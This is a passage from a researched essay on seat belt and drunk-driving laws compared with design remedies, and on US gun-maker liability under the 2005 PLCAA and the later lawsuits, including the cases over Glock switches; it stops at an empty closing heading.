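Cohen and Einav tried to separate the effect of belt laws on belt use from the effect of belt use on deaths, using data from all 50 states and the District of Columbia for 1983 to 1997. Their figures on belt use came mainly from surveys in which observers at intersections counted people wearing belts, and their figures on deaths came from the federal record of fatal crashes.

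Deaths per mile are higher in states where more people wear seat belts, probably because people buckle up more where driving is dangerous. This makes belts appear to kill people in a simple comparison between states. To correct for this, Cohen and Einav first compared each state with itself over time, allowing for national trends. Then they used only the part of the change in belt use that the laws had produced, a technique economists call instrumental variables.

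The second step works only if a law reduces deaths solely by getting people to wear belts, and if states did not pass laws in response to rising deaths. Cohen and Einav found no sign that earlier trends in deaths predicted when a state would act. A federal survey of how the laws passed pointed to governors' priorities and crowded legislative calendars. Opponents mostly objected that the laws violated individual rights, or that police would use them to harass Black drivers. Cohen and Einav write that statistical studies did not support the concern about harassment.

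Enforcement made a large difference. In some states, police could fine people for not wearing a belt only after stopping them for another offense. These secondary laws raised belt use by about 11 percentage points. Primary laws, which let police stop a car for an unworn belt alone, raised it by about 22 points. The size of the fine had no detectable effect.

Each additional percentage point of belt use saved about 136 lives a year. On this basis, raising use from 68% to the federal target of 90% would save roughly 1,500 to 3,000 lives a year, depending on the form of the model. NHTSA's estimate was 5,536. Cohen and Einav traced the difference to NHTSA's use of two different groups. It estimated the effect of belt use from people in fatal crashes, but set its target for people observed at the roadside. As the 2024 figures show, those groups wear belts at very different rates. A law may mainly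 persuade careful drivers, who were already less likely to crash, so roadside use could rise a lot while deaths fell by less than NHTSA expected.

In *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022) reproduced the main results and extended the data to 2019. They found that primary laws reduced deaths among vehicle occupants by 5% to 9%. Secondary laws had a smaller effect, which disappeared in some versions of the analysis.

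By these estimates, the difference in lives saved is much smaller between belt laws and airbags than between belts and airbags. At 136 lives per percentage point, primary laws in every state would save about 3,000 people a year, and secondary laws about 1,500. Airbags saved between 2,200 and 2,900 in 2012, depending on the method. Kahane credits the laws with more. In his model, all vehicle safety technologies together saved 4,835 lives in 1984 and about 11,300 in 1988, and he attributes the increase to the belt laws. Even if the laws caused only half of it, they saved more people in 1988 than airbags did in 2012.

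Belt laws have probably saved more lives than airbags, partly because they started several years earlier. So a behavioral remedy can save more lives than a design remedy even when an industry promotes it to avoid the design remedy. But the laws also depended on design. Nobody can obey a belt law in a car without belts, and carmakers spent money on the campaign only because they faced a rule that would force them to change their cars.

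### The airbags that killed children

Early airbags killed some people who would otherwise have survived. NHTSA attributes more than 290 deaths between 1990 and 2008 to frontal airbags, mostly in low-speed crashes. Most of the dead were children, including babies in rear-facing seats, and some were small adults sitting close to the steering wheel.

These airbags inflated fast and hard largely because the federal crash test required them to stop an unbelted dummy the size of an average man. In 1997 NHTSA allowed carmakers to use a milder test, and they installed less powerful airbags from the 1998 models onward. By then about two-thirds of people wore belts, which made weaker airbags easier to accept. Later designs detect a child or small adult and either stay folded or inflate more gently.

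The deaths, some of them in minor collisions, amount to less than 1% of the lives that Kahane credits to airbags through 2012, but they weaken the claim that airbags need nothing from users. Kahane writes that parents can eliminate the risk by putting children 12 and under in the back seat with the right restraint, or by turning the airbag off in vehicles where that isn't possible. Parents have to remember to do this on every trip, as drivers have to remember to buckle their belts.

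### Do safer cars make people drive worse?

In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that drivers who feel protected take more risks, which offsets some or all of the benefit of safer cars. Researchers call this the Peltzman effect or risk compensation. If he was right, seat belts would protect people inside the car but endanger people outside it. A rise in pedestrian deaths as belt use increased would therefore be evidence that people were driving less carefully.

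Cohen and Einav looked for such a rise among pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. A simple comparison between states showed one, which probably explains why some earlier researchers thought they had confirmed Peltzman's theory. The rise disappeared when Cohen and Einav compared each state with itself over time and used only the changes in belt use caused by laws.

In one version of their analysis, Cohen and Einav found that deaths outside the car rose by about 9% in states that had primary laws from the start, an anomaly they could not explain. Even if drivers' carelessness caused the whole increase, it would have canceled only part of the benefit. About 5,000 people outside cars and 35,000 people inside them died each year in this period. A 9% rise in deaths outside cars is roughly 440 more deaths a year, while the 6% fall in deaths inside them, from the same version of the analysis,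 is about 2,100 fewer.

Anderson and colleagues mostly found no effect on people outside the car either, even with 22 more years of data. But in three of the four analyses that gave populous states more weight, deaths outside the car rose after a state upgraded from a secondary to a primary law. Some risk compensation may therefore exist, but deaths among everyone else would have had to rise by 35% to 63% to cancel a 5% to 9% fall in occupant deaths, and neither study found a rise close to that.

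## Why did campaigns against drunk driving work?

Between 1982 and 1998, the share of American road deaths that involved a drunk driver fell from 48% to 30%. Laws aimed at drinkers caused much of that fall. Their success is the strongest evidence against the view that targeting users always distracts from fixing the product.

Police and courts measure drunkenness by blood alcohol concentration (BAC), the grams of alcohol in a deciliter of blood. Official figures count a death as an alcohol-impaired-driving death if at least one driver in the crash had a BAC of 0.08 or more. NHTSA's *Alcohol-Impaired Driving* (2026) cautions that this does not prove alcohol caused the crash.

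| Year | Alcohol-impaired driving deaths | Share of all road deaths | Deaths per 100 million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1982 | 21,113 | 48% | about 1.3 |
| 1998 | 12,546 | 30% | 0.48 |
| 2007 | 12,998 | 32% | 0.43 |
| 2019 | 10,196 | 28% | 0.31 |
| 2021 | 13,599 | 31% | 0.43 |
| 2024 | 11,904 | 30% | 0.36 |

The 1982 count comes from *State of Drunk Driving Fatalities in America* (2026) and the 1982 share from the National Safety Council's *Alcohol-Impaired Driving*. The 1982 rate is that share multiplied by 2.76, the number of road deaths of all kinds per 100 million vehicle miles in NIAAA's *Total and alcohol-related traffic fatality rates per 100 million vehicle miles traveled*. The figures for 1998 and 2007 come from NHTSA's *2007 Traffic Safety Annual Assessment*. There is no count for 2025 yet because test results arrive late.

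Drunk-driving deaths fell by 44% from 1982 to 2024. Deaths per mile driven fell further, by about 73%, because Americans now drive much more. But nearly all the progress specific to alcohol came before 1998. Since then, the rate of drunk-driving deaths has fallen by a quarter, and so has the rate of all road deaths.

### MADD and the new laws

Before 1980 most state laws banned "driving while intoxicated" without defining it. According to *Drunk Driving Legislation and Traffic Fatalities* (Freeman, 2005), this left police and courts a lot of discretion, and even chronic offenders often received only a small fine. In 1980 Candy Lightner founded Mothers Against Drunk Driving (MADD) in California, after a repeat offender killed her 13-year-old daughter.

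MADD wanted a drinking age of 21, a numerical limit on blood alcohol, and prompt license suspension after a failed test. In 1984 Congress voted to withhold highway money from states that let people under 21 buy alcohol. *Preventing Impaired Driving* reports that only 25 states had a drinking age of 21 that year, but all 50 did by 1988. Congress later used the same threat to spread the blood alcohol limit of 0.08, which every state had by 2005. Freeman thinks these threats arguably did more than pressure from MADD or insurers.

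### How much credit do the laws deserve?

Cars became safer over the same period, the population aged, and people drank slightly less. Dang (2008), in *Statistical Analysis of Alcohol-Related Driving Trends, 1982-2005*, separated these influences using federal records of drivers in fatal crashes. She measured the share of those drivers with a BAC of 0.08 or more. Safer cars protect sober and drunk people alike, so they should not change that share much.

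In her model, the share falls by 13.5 percentage points, from 34.9% under the laws and population of the early 1980s to 21.4% in 1998.

- Changes in who was driving account for 7.5 points. There were fewer people aged 18 to 34 and more women, who are much less likely to drive drunk.
- Lower alcohol consumption per person accounts for 0.5 points.
- State laws account for the remaining 5.5 points, or about 41% of the fall.

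The laws still saved many lives. Dang's model implies that without them, about 35% more drunk drivers would have been in fatal crashes in 1998, if the number of sober drivers had stayed the same. If deaths had risen in proportion, about 4,400 more people would have died that year, which is more than the number of people frontal airbags saved in 2012.

The split is rough, however. Dang had no national data on how hard police enforced the laws or how many chapters MADD had in each state, so the 5.5 points include some of the effect of policing and publicity. If Americans were turning against drunk driving anyway, the figure may also include some of that change.

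### Which measures worked?

The drinking age provides some of the best evidence because states both lowered and raised it. *The Minimum Legal Drinking Age* (Toomey, Rosenfeld and Wagenaar, 1996) reports that 29 states lowered it between 1970 and 1975 and that teenage crashes then rose. A review of more than 49 studies, described in *Environmental and Contextual Considerations*, found that alcohol-related crashes rose by 10% when states lowered the age. When states raised it to 21, such crashes fell by an average of 16% among people under 21. An unrelated trend could explain both changes only if it had reversed just when the laws did. But a drinking age also restricts sellers, so it is not purely a measure against users.

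Researchers disagree about whether lowering the legal blood alcohol limit from 0.10 to 0.08 reduced deaths. CDC's *Reducing Alcohol-Impaired Driving* reports a median drop of 7% in alcohol-related deaths across seven studies, and Newswise reports a meta-analysis estimate of a 9.2% drop in fatal alcohol-related crashes. Freeman compared states before and after they changed their limits and found little or no effect. He argued that earlier studies overstated the certainty of their results. A state's death rate is similar from one year to the next, so 20 years of data from one state contain much less information than 20 independent observations.

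The same dispute has resumed over a limit of 0.05, which only Utah has adopted so far. The motoring association AAA estimates in *0.05 BAC Per Se* (2026) that adopting this limit nationwide would save 1,302 lives. Yet 68% of alcohol-impaired driving deaths in 2024 involved a driver at 0.15 or above, so a lower limit would probably have to influence people who already ignore the current one. AAA argues that earlier reductions did influence such drivers.

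License suspension works when it comes quickly. *Effects of Drivers' License Suspension Policies on Alcohol-Related Crash Involvement* (Wagenaar and Maldonado-Molina, 2007) followed 46 states over time. Laws that suspended a license soon after a failed test, before any conviction, reduced alcohol-related involvement in fatal crashes by about 5%, while laws that suspended it only after conviction had no detectable effect. Freeman also found, in every version of his analysis, that immediate suspension reduced deaths.

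At sobriety checkpoints, police stop drivers to look for signs of drinking. The Community Guide's *Motor Vehicle Injury Alcohol-Impaired Driving*, a review of research for public health officials, found a median fall of 8.9% in deaths thought to involve alcohol across ten American studies. American police must have a reason to suspect drinking before they test anyone. In countries where police can test any driver they stop, the same review found a median fall of 18% in crashes, not deaths. Mexico introduced checkpoints city by city from 2013, so researchers could compare cities that had them with cities that did not yet. *Evaluation of the national sobriety checkpoints program in Mexico* found 12.3% fewer road deaths per 10,000 passenger vehicles in cities with checkpoints.

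An alcohol ignition interlock keeps a car from starting until the driver passes a breath test. Courts and licensing agencies order them for convicted drunk drivers. *Effectiveness of Ignition Interlocks for Preventing Alcohol-Impaired Driving and Alcohol-Related Crashes* (Elder et al., 2011) found that rearrests were a median of 67% lower while the device was in the car. After its removal, offenders were rearrested about as often as those who had never had one, so the device does not seem to change drivers' habits.

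*Impact of State Ignition Interlock Laws on Alcohol-Involved Crash Deaths in the United States* (Kaufman and Wiebe, 2016) linked laws that require interlocks for all convicted drunk drivers to 15% fewer alcohol-involved crash deaths. That seems high, because only 6% of alcohol-impaired drivers in fatal crashes in 2024 had a drunk driving conviction in the previous five years. Most of the effect would have to come from people who had never been convicted but feared getting an interlock. States that pass such laws may also be doing other things to reduce drunk driving.

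Higher alcohol taxes reduce drunk driving without anyone having to identify drunk drivers. *Effects of Alcohol Tax and Price Policies on Morbidity and Mortality* (Wagenaar, Tobler and Komro, 2010) pooled earlier studies and estimated that doubling alcohol taxes would reduce traffic deaths by about 11%. But Dang found that taxes changed very little relative to the price of a drink, so they cannot explain much of the American decline.

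### Why certainty matters more than severity

The sociologist H. Laurence Ross spent much of his career studying why some crackdowns on drunk driving work and others don't. A simple model of deterrence is

expected penalty = chance of getting caught × size of the penalty.

In this model, doubling the penalty deters people as much as doubling the chance of getting caught. Ross concluded in *Deterring the Drinking Driver* (1982) that real drivers respond much more to how likely they think they are to get caught than to the size of the penalty.

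His main case was Britain's Road Safety Act of 1967, which set a blood alcohol limit of 0.08 percent and introduced roadside breath tests amid heavy publicity. Serious casualties on weekend nights, when people drink most, fell by about two-thirds at first. Casualties during commuting hours, when few people had been drinking, showed no comparable fall. But police tested few drivers, the public gradually noticed, and most of the benefit was gone within a few years. Casualties fell again in Cheshire in 1975, when police temporarily tested far more drivers.

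Harsher penalties alone worked less well. In late 1970 Chicago's traffic court announced that drunk drivers would spend seven days in jail. Ross and his colleagues could not distinguish any effect on deaths from ordinary variation. Severe penalties also give judges and juries a reason not to convict.

Ross's conclusion fits the difference between quick and delayed license suspension. The effect of seat belt laws likewise depended on police powers to stop cars, not on the size of the fine. But severity also matters. Hansen (2015), in *Punishment and Deterrence*, compared otherwise nearly identical drivers in Washington State whose measured BAC fell just above or just below a legal threshold. Those just over the 0.08 limit were 17% less likely to reoffend. Those just over 0.15, where penalties are harsher, were a further 9% less likely. The police had already caught these drivers, so punishment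 was no longer a remote possibility for them. Hansen concluded that a 0.05 limit would save relatively few lives and that penalties should instead rise steadily with BAC.

Publicity helps when it tells people about a real risk of getting caught. *Effectiveness of Mass Media Campaigns for Reducing Drinking and Driving and Alcohol-Involved Crashes* (Elder et al., 2004) reports a median fall of 13% in alcohol-related crashes after well-made campaigns, but most of these ran alongside enforcement or other prevention work. Even that combination does not guarantee success. *A systematic review* includes a national campaign of advertising and policing around Labor Day in 2006. Alcohol-related deaths numbered 17,602 that year, compared with 17,590 the year before. Annual totals can hide a brief effect from a campaign lasting a few weeks, but these show no sign of a lasting one.

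### Was the "killer drunk" a framing too?

In *The Culture of Public Problems* (1981), the sociologist Joseph Gusfield argued that officials and researchers had turned a complicated transport problem into a moral drama about one bad person, the "killer drunk". In public discussion, people treated counts of crashes in which a driver had been drinking as counts of crashes that drinking had caused. They then asked how to punish the drinker, and gave less attention to why his car protected him so badly, why he had no other way home, or who had sold him the drinks.

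The 2024 figures support part of this argument. Of the people who died in alcohol-impaired crashes, 61% were the impaired drivers and 12% were their passengers. Among the impaired drivers of cars and light trucks who died and whose seat belt use was known, 64% were not wearing a belt. Safer vehicle interiors or better guardrails could save many people like these, as Baker and Haddon pointed out in 1974.

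Gusfield's argument does not show that alcohol is a minor cause of fatal crashes. IIHS's *Fatality Facts 2024* states that the probability of a fatal crash rises significantly above a BAC of 0.05 and even faster above 0.08. The campaign also did not prevent cars from being redesigned. Congress passed the drinking age law in July 1984, the same month that Elizabeth Dole issued the rule that led to airbags. The image of the "killer drunk" may have misrepresented the typical death, but it helped to pass laws that saved thousands of people a year.

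### "Drink responsibly"

The alcohol industry also asks drinkers to change, with messages such as "drink responsibly". *Defining Strategies for Promoting Product Through "Drink Responsibly" Messages in Magazine Ads for Beer, Spirits and Alcopops* (Smith, Cukier and Jernigan, 2014) examined advertisements in American magazines from 2008 to 2010. About 87% carried such a message. None of the messages defined responsible drinking or advised people not to drink in particular situations, and most also promoted the product.

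*The Effects of Responsible Drinking Messages on Attentional Allocation and Drinking Behaviour* (Moss et al., 2015) found that students in a simulated bar drank more when posters urged responsible drinking than when the posters did not. One experiment with students is weak evidence about the public, but there is no good evidence that the industry's slogans reduce drunk driving. Ross's work suggests why: a driver can't tell whether he has broken a rule to drink "responsibly", and nobody will stop him if he has. "Responsible gambling" slogans are similarly vague.

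The industry nevertheless associates itself with the decline in deaths. Responsibility.org, whose board consists of companies such as Bacardi and Diageo, reports in *State of Drunk Driving Fatalities in America* that more than 120,000 lives have been saved since its founding in 1991. One gets this total by assuming that deaths would otherwise have stayed at their 1991 level of 15,827 a year. It therefore includes every life saved by police, seat belts or an aging population.

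### The car that detects a drunk driver

In November 2021 Congress ordered a design remedy for drunk driving. The Infrastructure Investment and Jobs Act directs NHTSA to require technology in new passenger vehicles that detects an impaired driver from his driving or his BAC, and prevents or limits the car's operation. The system has to work passively, so the driver doesn't need to blow into a tube. MADD campaigned for this law too.

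Such technology could do much more good than a lower limit. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety has estimated that it could prevent more than 9,000 deaths a year once every car has it, which would take decades because people keep old cars.

NHTSA was supposed to issue the rule by November 2024. It still had not done so in late October 2026, according to *KILL-SWITCH UPDATE* (Fix, 2026), an opinion column critical of the law. The agency is short of staff. Its workforce fell from a peak of 790 employees in 2024 to 554 in January 2026, according to *NHTSA Facing Implementation Backlog On Mandated Safety Rules* (Legis1, 2026). Opponents call the technology a "kill switch", and social media posts have warned that it will arrive in 2027. *Car 'Kill Switches' Aren't Coming In 2027* (Hughes, 2026) explains that the government will not remotely turn off anyone's car in 2027.

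A better objection is that the technology would sometimes stop sober drivers. Fix cites a warning from NHTSA that even a system with 99.9% accuracy could make millions of errors a year. As a hypothetical example, suppose the driver is drunk on 5,000 of every million trips. A detector that is right 99.9% of the time would stop 4,995 of those trips, but it would also stop 995 of the 995,000 sober ones. About one in six of the drivers it stopped would be sober. The public rejected the seat belt interlock in 1974, even though drivers could satisfy it just by buckling up. A sober driver wrongly identified as drunk may have no such simple remedy.

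### When can targeting users work?

Drunk driving suited a campaign against users unusually well. Lawmakers could define the offense by a blood alcohol limit, and police could test for it at the roadside in a few minutes. Tired drivers are dangerous too, but police have no comparable roadside test for fatigue, so a law against drowsy driving is much harder to enforce.

The conduct also has to be deterrable. Many drinkers decide how to get home while they are still sober enough to think about losing their license. People dependent on alcohol may not respond the same way, which could be one reason progress slowed once most states had passed the main laws.

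Finally, the conduct has to account for a large share of the harm. Drunk drivers were involved in nearly half of American road deaths in 1982, so a measure that prevented even 10% of those deaths would have saved about 2,100 people a year. Driver error as a whole contributes to more deaths than alcohol does, but it consists of unrelated lapses, most of them unintended, and no single law or test could address them all.

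## Why are gun makers rarely liable for shootings in the United States?

American gun makers are rarely liable for shootings because a 2005 federal law bars most lawsuits against them over crimes people commit with guns. Courts had often rejected such lawsuits before then. Blaming the user also fits guns better than cars, because most drivers who crash did not mean to hurt anyone, while a robber who shoots a cashier usually pulled the trigger on purpose.

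### The industry's argument

A gun that fires where its owner points it works as its maker intended. Hunters and people defending themselves need it to be able to injure, so a maker can't remove that danger the way GM could have moved the Corvair's steering shaft. A gun usually passes through a distributor, a licensed dealer and a buyer, and often a thief or trafficker, before it is used in a crime. The maker has never met the person who commits the crime, and criminal law already punishes that person.

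The industry also argues that legislatures should decide who may own which guns. In its view, if juries could award damages for lawful sales, one large verdict could change what stores across the country stock without a vote by any elected official. Companies would have to pay lawyers even in cases they won, and people would find it harder to exercise their constitutional right to own a gun if few companies could afford to make them.

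The industry's trade group, the National Shooting Sports Foundation, compares suing gun makers to holding Ford and the brewer Anheuser-Busch responsible for drunk driving, according to *US Supreme Court rebuffs challenge to New York law allowing lawsuits*, a Reuters report in the Miami Herald. Ford doesn't owe damages merely because a drunk person drove one of its cars, so the comparison is partly fair. But since *Larsen*, Ford can owe damages if its design made someone's injuries worse, even if a drunk driver caused the crash. Many states also let victims sue a bar that served an obviously drunk customer. The comparison therefore supports treating gun makers like other companies, but the 2005 law gives them more protection than other companies get.

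### The city lawsuits

In the late 1990s, cities began suing the gun industry for the cost of gun crime. The Congressional Research Service's *The Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act* (2025) describes two kinds of suit. In a suit over gun design, New Orleans argued that makers were negligent for not using technology that would stop anyone but the registered owner from firing a gun.

In November 1998, Chicago sued 22 gun manufacturers, 12 stores and 4 distributors, claiming that they had created a public nuisance, which is an unreasonable interference with something the whole public has a right to, such as safe streets. Under this theory, the companies could be liable for supplying the illegal market through careless sales and marketing, even if their guns were not defective. The city wanted the industry to cover extra costs for its police, fire department and public hospital.

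The suits had mixed results. Ohio's supreme court let Cincinnati's go ahead in 2002. In 2003, after a trial, a federal judge found that the industry had created a public nuisance in New York but dismissed the case because the NAACP, the civil rights group that brought it, had no standing to sue. Illinois's supreme court threw out Chicago's suit in 2004, a year before Congress acted.

In Congress, supporters of a liability shield warned that one successful suit could destroy the industry. Opponents replied that only 57 of the 10 million injury suits filed between 1993 and 2003 had involved gun companies. Both could be right, because a few suits can ruin a small industry if the damages are large. Senator Dianne Feinstein objected that no other industry had such immunity. An amendment by Senator Carl Levin would have kept companies liable for recklessness or gross negligence, but Congress left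 it out of the final law.

### What the 2005 law bars

The Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act, which took effect on October 26, 2005, bars lawsuits against licensed makers and sellers of guns, ammunition and their components for harm "resulting from the criminal or unlawful misuse" of those products (U.S. Code, *Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms*, 2010). Unlawful misuse means breaking any statute, ordinance or regulation on the use of the product, so the bar covers much more than murder. Congress also ordered courts to dismiss pending suits.

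In the findings of the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act, Congress described the harm in these suits as "solely caused by others". But a shooting, like a car crash, has several necessary causes. Congress could have accepted this and still decided, as a matter of policy, that only the shooter should pay, but it presented that policy as though it followed from the facts.

The Act allows six kinds of lawsuit.

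- A victim can sue someone convicted of transferring a gun while knowing that the recipient would use it in a violent or drug trafficking crime.
- A victim can sue a seller for negligent entrustment, which means supplying a gun to someone the seller knows, or should know, is likely to misuse it. The same exception covers negligence per se, which is negligence that consists of breaking a safety law.
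- Anyone can sue a maker or seller that knowingly broke a state or federal law on selling or marketing guns, if the violation was a proximate cause of the harm. Lawyers call this the predicate exception, because the suit rests on an underlying, or predicate, violation.
- A buyer can sue for breach of contract or warranty.
- An injured person can sue over a defect in design or manufacture that caused harm when someone used the gun as intended or in a reasonably foreseeable way.
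- The US Attorney General can enforce the federal gun laws.

A proximate cause is one that the law treats as close enough to the harm to justify liability. An injury can have more than one, but the Act's exception for defective products limits this. If a "volitional act that constituted a criminal offense" made the gun fire, the Act treats the crime as the sole proximate cause of the injury. Everytown Law's *VII. Product Defect Exception*, a guide from a gun-control group, explains that lawyers who bring defect cases therefore have to ask what made the gun fire and whether it was a crime.

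The clause applies even when nobody meant to hurt anyone. In 2016 a 14-year-old in Pennsylvania shot and killed his 13-year-old friend, J.R. Gustafson, with a pistol he believed was unloaded because someone had removed the magazine. A round was still in the chamber. Gustafson's parents argued that the pistol should have had a magazine disconnect, a part that stops a gun from firing without its magazine. The shooter had admitted in juvenile court to committing a crime. Pennsylvania's supreme court ruled for the manufacturer in March 2025. In its *Brief for the United States in Opposition* (2025), the federal government asked the US Supreme Court to let that decision stand.

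The teenager's carelessness was about as foreseeable as someone wiping a food slicer with its guard off, but the Act prevented a jury from considering whether the missing disconnect was a design defect. A gun maker's duty ends when the shooter is guilty, unlike a carmaker's duty, which continues even when the driver is at fault.

### One shooting, step by step

Suppose a woman with no criminal record buys a pistol at a licensed store for her boyfriend, whose felony conviction bars him from owning one. He robs a pharmacy with it and shoots the pharmacist, who survives and sues the pistol's maker.

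1. The maker has a federal license and the pistol is a firearm, so the Act covers both.
2. The injury resulted from a crime, so the Act bars the suit unless an exception applies.
3. The pharmacist argues that the design was defective, because a pistol that recognized its owner would not have fired for the boyfriend. But the boyfriend pulled the trigger deliberately, and doing so was a crime. The Act treats him as the sole proximate cause, and the claim fails.
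4. The pharmacist tries negligent entrustment. That exception covers sellers, a term the Act defines to include dealers and importers but not a domestic manufacturer. If the store's staff watched the boyfriend choose the pistol and hand over the cash, the pharmacist may be able to sue the store.
5. If the staff also knowingly let the woman name herself as the real buyer on the federal form, the predicate exception applies to the store. To use it against the maker, the pharmacist has to show that the maker itself knowingly broke a law on selling or marketing guns, and that this helped cause the shooting.
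6. The pharmacist bought nothing from the maker, so there is no contract or warranty to enforce.

The maker will probably get the case dismissed before it has to hand over internal documents, but the store might face a trial. If the woman had bought the pistol for herself and it had fired when she dropped it, she could have sued the maker over the pistol's design, because no criminal act would have caused it to fire.

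### No safety regulator either

The federal Consumer Product Safety Commission can set safety standards for products such as toasters and toy guns, but not for firearms. Congress excluded firearms when it created the agency in 1972, and in 1976 it barred the agency from restricting ammunition. The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives licenses manufacturers and traces guns from crimes, but it sets no general safety standards for the design of American-made pistols. During the debate on the 2005 Act, Senator Barbara Boxer submitted an amendment that would have held domestic handguns to the standards for imported ones, but it did not become law.

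The gun industry's argument that courts should leave guns to legislatures is weaker than the similar argument GM made in *Larsen*, because a federal agency was at least writing standards for cars. Congress blocked most lawsuits against gun makers over shootings without giving any agency the job of making guns safer, and for many years it also discouraged federal research on gun injuries.

### Sandy Hook and the advertising argument

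In December 2012 a 20-year-old man killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut. He used a rifle sold under Remington's Bushmaster brand. Some of the families sued, and their most successful argument was that Remington had broken Connecticut's unfair trade practices law by advertising the rifle for "waging war and killing human beings", and that the killer, who had dreamed as a child of joining the army, was especially susceptible to this.

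The main question in the case was whether a general consumer law counts as a statute "applicable to" the marketing of guns. Federal appeals courts had interpreted those words narrowly. In 2008 the Second Circuit ruled that New York City could not rely on a general criminal nuisance law, and in 2009 the Ninth Circuit reached the same conclusion about California's nuisance law. But in 2019 Connecticut's supreme court ruled that "applicable" mainly means capable of being applied. It noted that states have long used consumer laws to regulate the advertising of dangerous goods, and it allowed the suit to proceed.

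Remington went bankrupt in 2018 and again in 2020, and the families settled for $73 million in 2022. No jury decided whether the advertisements had influenced the killer, and the families would have had trouble proving it because his mother had bought the rifle. Still, the settlement showed that a large claim could survive the Act if it concerned the maker's own conduct, in this case its advertising.

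### State accountability laws

At least nine states have since passed laws intended to satisfy the predicate exception. General nuisance laws had failed in federal court because they were not about guns, so these laws explicitly mention the gun industry. New York passed the first in 2021. Its law lets officials and private citizens sue companies that fail to use "reasonable controls and procedures" to keep their guns from illegal use, according to Bloomberg Law's *Justices Won't Hear Gun Industry Challenge to NY Liability Law* (2026).

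Opponents think these laws defeat the purpose of the Act. In *Cynical Strategies To Subvert The Protection Of Lawful Commerce In Arms Act* (2026), John Commerford, a gun-rights advocate, calls them an explicit attempt to subvert it. He has a point, because if a state can make it illegal for a gun company to act unreasonably, almost any negligence claim can be restated as a statutory violation. But Congress wrote the exception to cover violations of both state and federal laws, and did not say how specific those laws had to be.

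The Second Circuit upheld New York's law in 2025. The trade group and several manufacturers appealed to the Supreme Court, and 77 members of Congress led by Cruz and Fry supported them in *Brief for U.S. Senator Ted Cruz, U.S. Representative Russell Fry* (2026). On June 15, 2026, the Court declined to hear the case, which leaves the law in force but does not mean that the justices approve of it.

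The Supreme Court may soon take up a related dispute. Karen Lowy, who was wounded in a 2022 shooting at a school in Washington, sued Daniel Defense and other companies over their advertising. The companies have asked the Court to review a February 2026 decision by the Fourth Circuit, and the justices were due to consider the request on December 4, according to the docket of *Daniel Defense, LLC, et al., Petitioners v. Karen Lowy* (2026).

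### Mexico's lawsuit

Mexico sued seven American gun makers and a distributor in 2021. It claimed that the companies kept supplying dealers they knew sold to traffickers, and that they designed and marketed some guns to appeal to drug cartels. About two-thirds of the guns Mexico recovered and US officials traced between 2019 and 2024 came from the United States. Police choose which guns to submit for tracing, so the traced guns are not a random sample of Mexican crime guns.

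Mexico relied on the predicate exception and argued that the companies had aided and abetted illegal sales. The Supreme Court unanimously ruled against it on June 5, 2025, in *Smith & Wesson v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos*. The justices reasoned that a merchant does not become an accomplice just by knowing that some customers will misuse her goods. She must take part in the crime and want it to succeed. Mexico had not tied the companies to particular illegal sales and had at most described indifference. Mexico also objected to the design of military-style rifles, but the justices noted that these were popular with law-abiding buyers too.

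This was the Court's first substantive ruling on the Act, and it ended Mexico's case against the two remaining companies. But the Court confirmed that a maker can be liable for a third party's crime if its own knowing violation helped cause the harm. Both sides in the lawsuits against the pistol maker Glock now cite the ruling.

### Pistols that convert to automatic fire

A semi-automatic pistol fires one shot for each pull of the trigger. A "Glock switch" is a small illegal part that makes it keep firing while the trigger is held down. The Superior Court of New Jersey's *Order Denying Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) summarizes New Jersey's complaint, which alleges that anyone can install a switch in minutes for less than $20 and that the pistol can then fire up to 1,200 rounds per minute. The complaint also alleges that 28 rounds fired in little more than a second injured three people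 in a 2023 shooting in Newark.

New Jersey alleges that Glock's design is at fault because it leaves a part called the trigger bar easy to reach from outside. The state also alleges that Glock ignored repeated requests from officials to change the design, though it had shown in Europe that it could. Glock replies that its pistols are safe when they leave the factory and that criminals turn them into different weapons. Possessing a switch, the device that makes a pistol fire automatically, is already a federal crime, even without a gun.

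Judge Lisa Adubato refused to dismiss the suit in October 2025. Under New Jersey law, a maker can be liable for misuse that was "objectively foreseeable", and she thought the state had sufficiently alleged that the misuse here was foreseeable. She distinguished the suit from Mexico's because New Jersey had described specific violations and a deliberate choice to keep the design. At this stage she had to assume the state's allegations were true, so she did not decide whether they were.

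It is hard to predict whether higher courts will agree. Glock's alleged conduct is more specific than anything in Mexico's complaint, and the proposed remedy would leave lawful owners with a pistol that works normally. But keeping a convenient design while knowing that criminals exploit it could be the kind of indifference the Supreme Court said was not enough for liability.

By March 2026, courts had refused five times to dismiss suits of this kind, according to Everytown Law's *In Major Victory for Public Safety, Baltimore & Maryland Lawsuit* (2026), an announcement from Baltimore's lawyers. The Baltimore case moved to discovery, in which each side has to hand over evidence. In Chicago, a judge refused in April to let Glock appeal early (Beecher Local, *Glock can't appeal judge's greenlighting of Chicago's 'switches' suit*, 2026). Delaware sued Glock in October (Reynolds, *Jennings sues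 Glock gun manufacturer in first-of-its-kind automatic weapons case*, 2026). Minnesota's suit was still pending in mid-November, when detectives in one county announced that they had seized nearly 1,000 switches (O'Neal, *1,000 'Glock switch' machine gun conversion devices seized in Hennepin Co*, 2026).

Glock has released a new pistol, the Model V, and says it has made extensive efforts to prevent conversion. Within days, people posted videos that appeared to show converted Model Vs, according to FOX 9's *Despite new Glock models, Minnesota charges ahead with lawsuit against gunmaker*. If the videos are genuine, they support both Glock's claim that determined criminals will get around a design and Minnesota's claim that the company has not done enough. A redesign could still be useful if it made conversion slow or difficult enough to deter many people.

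Some states have tried to ban such pistols instead. The National Rifle Association and others have sued over Maryland's ban, which is due to take effect on January 1, 2027 (Bloomberg Tax, *NRA, Firearms Advocates Sue Maryland Over State's Glock Ban*, 2026). A federal judge temporarily blocked Connecticut's ban in October 2026 (Dwyer, *Judge pauses CT ban on sale of 'convertible pistols'*, 2026). Legislatures that pass such bans can therefore expect a constitutional challenge, even though the industry says regulating guns is their job.

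Congress could still end the lawsuits. In June 2026, Senator John Cornyn and 15 Republican colleagues introduced a bill to strengthen the Act, according to his office's announcement, *Cornyn, Senate GOP Colleagues Introduce Bill to Increase Protections for Firearms Industry* (2026). A draft of the bill, the *Stopping Harmful and Outrageous Torts Act* (2026), would require courts to immediately dismiss pending suits that fall under its revised definitions.

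### Do guns kill people?

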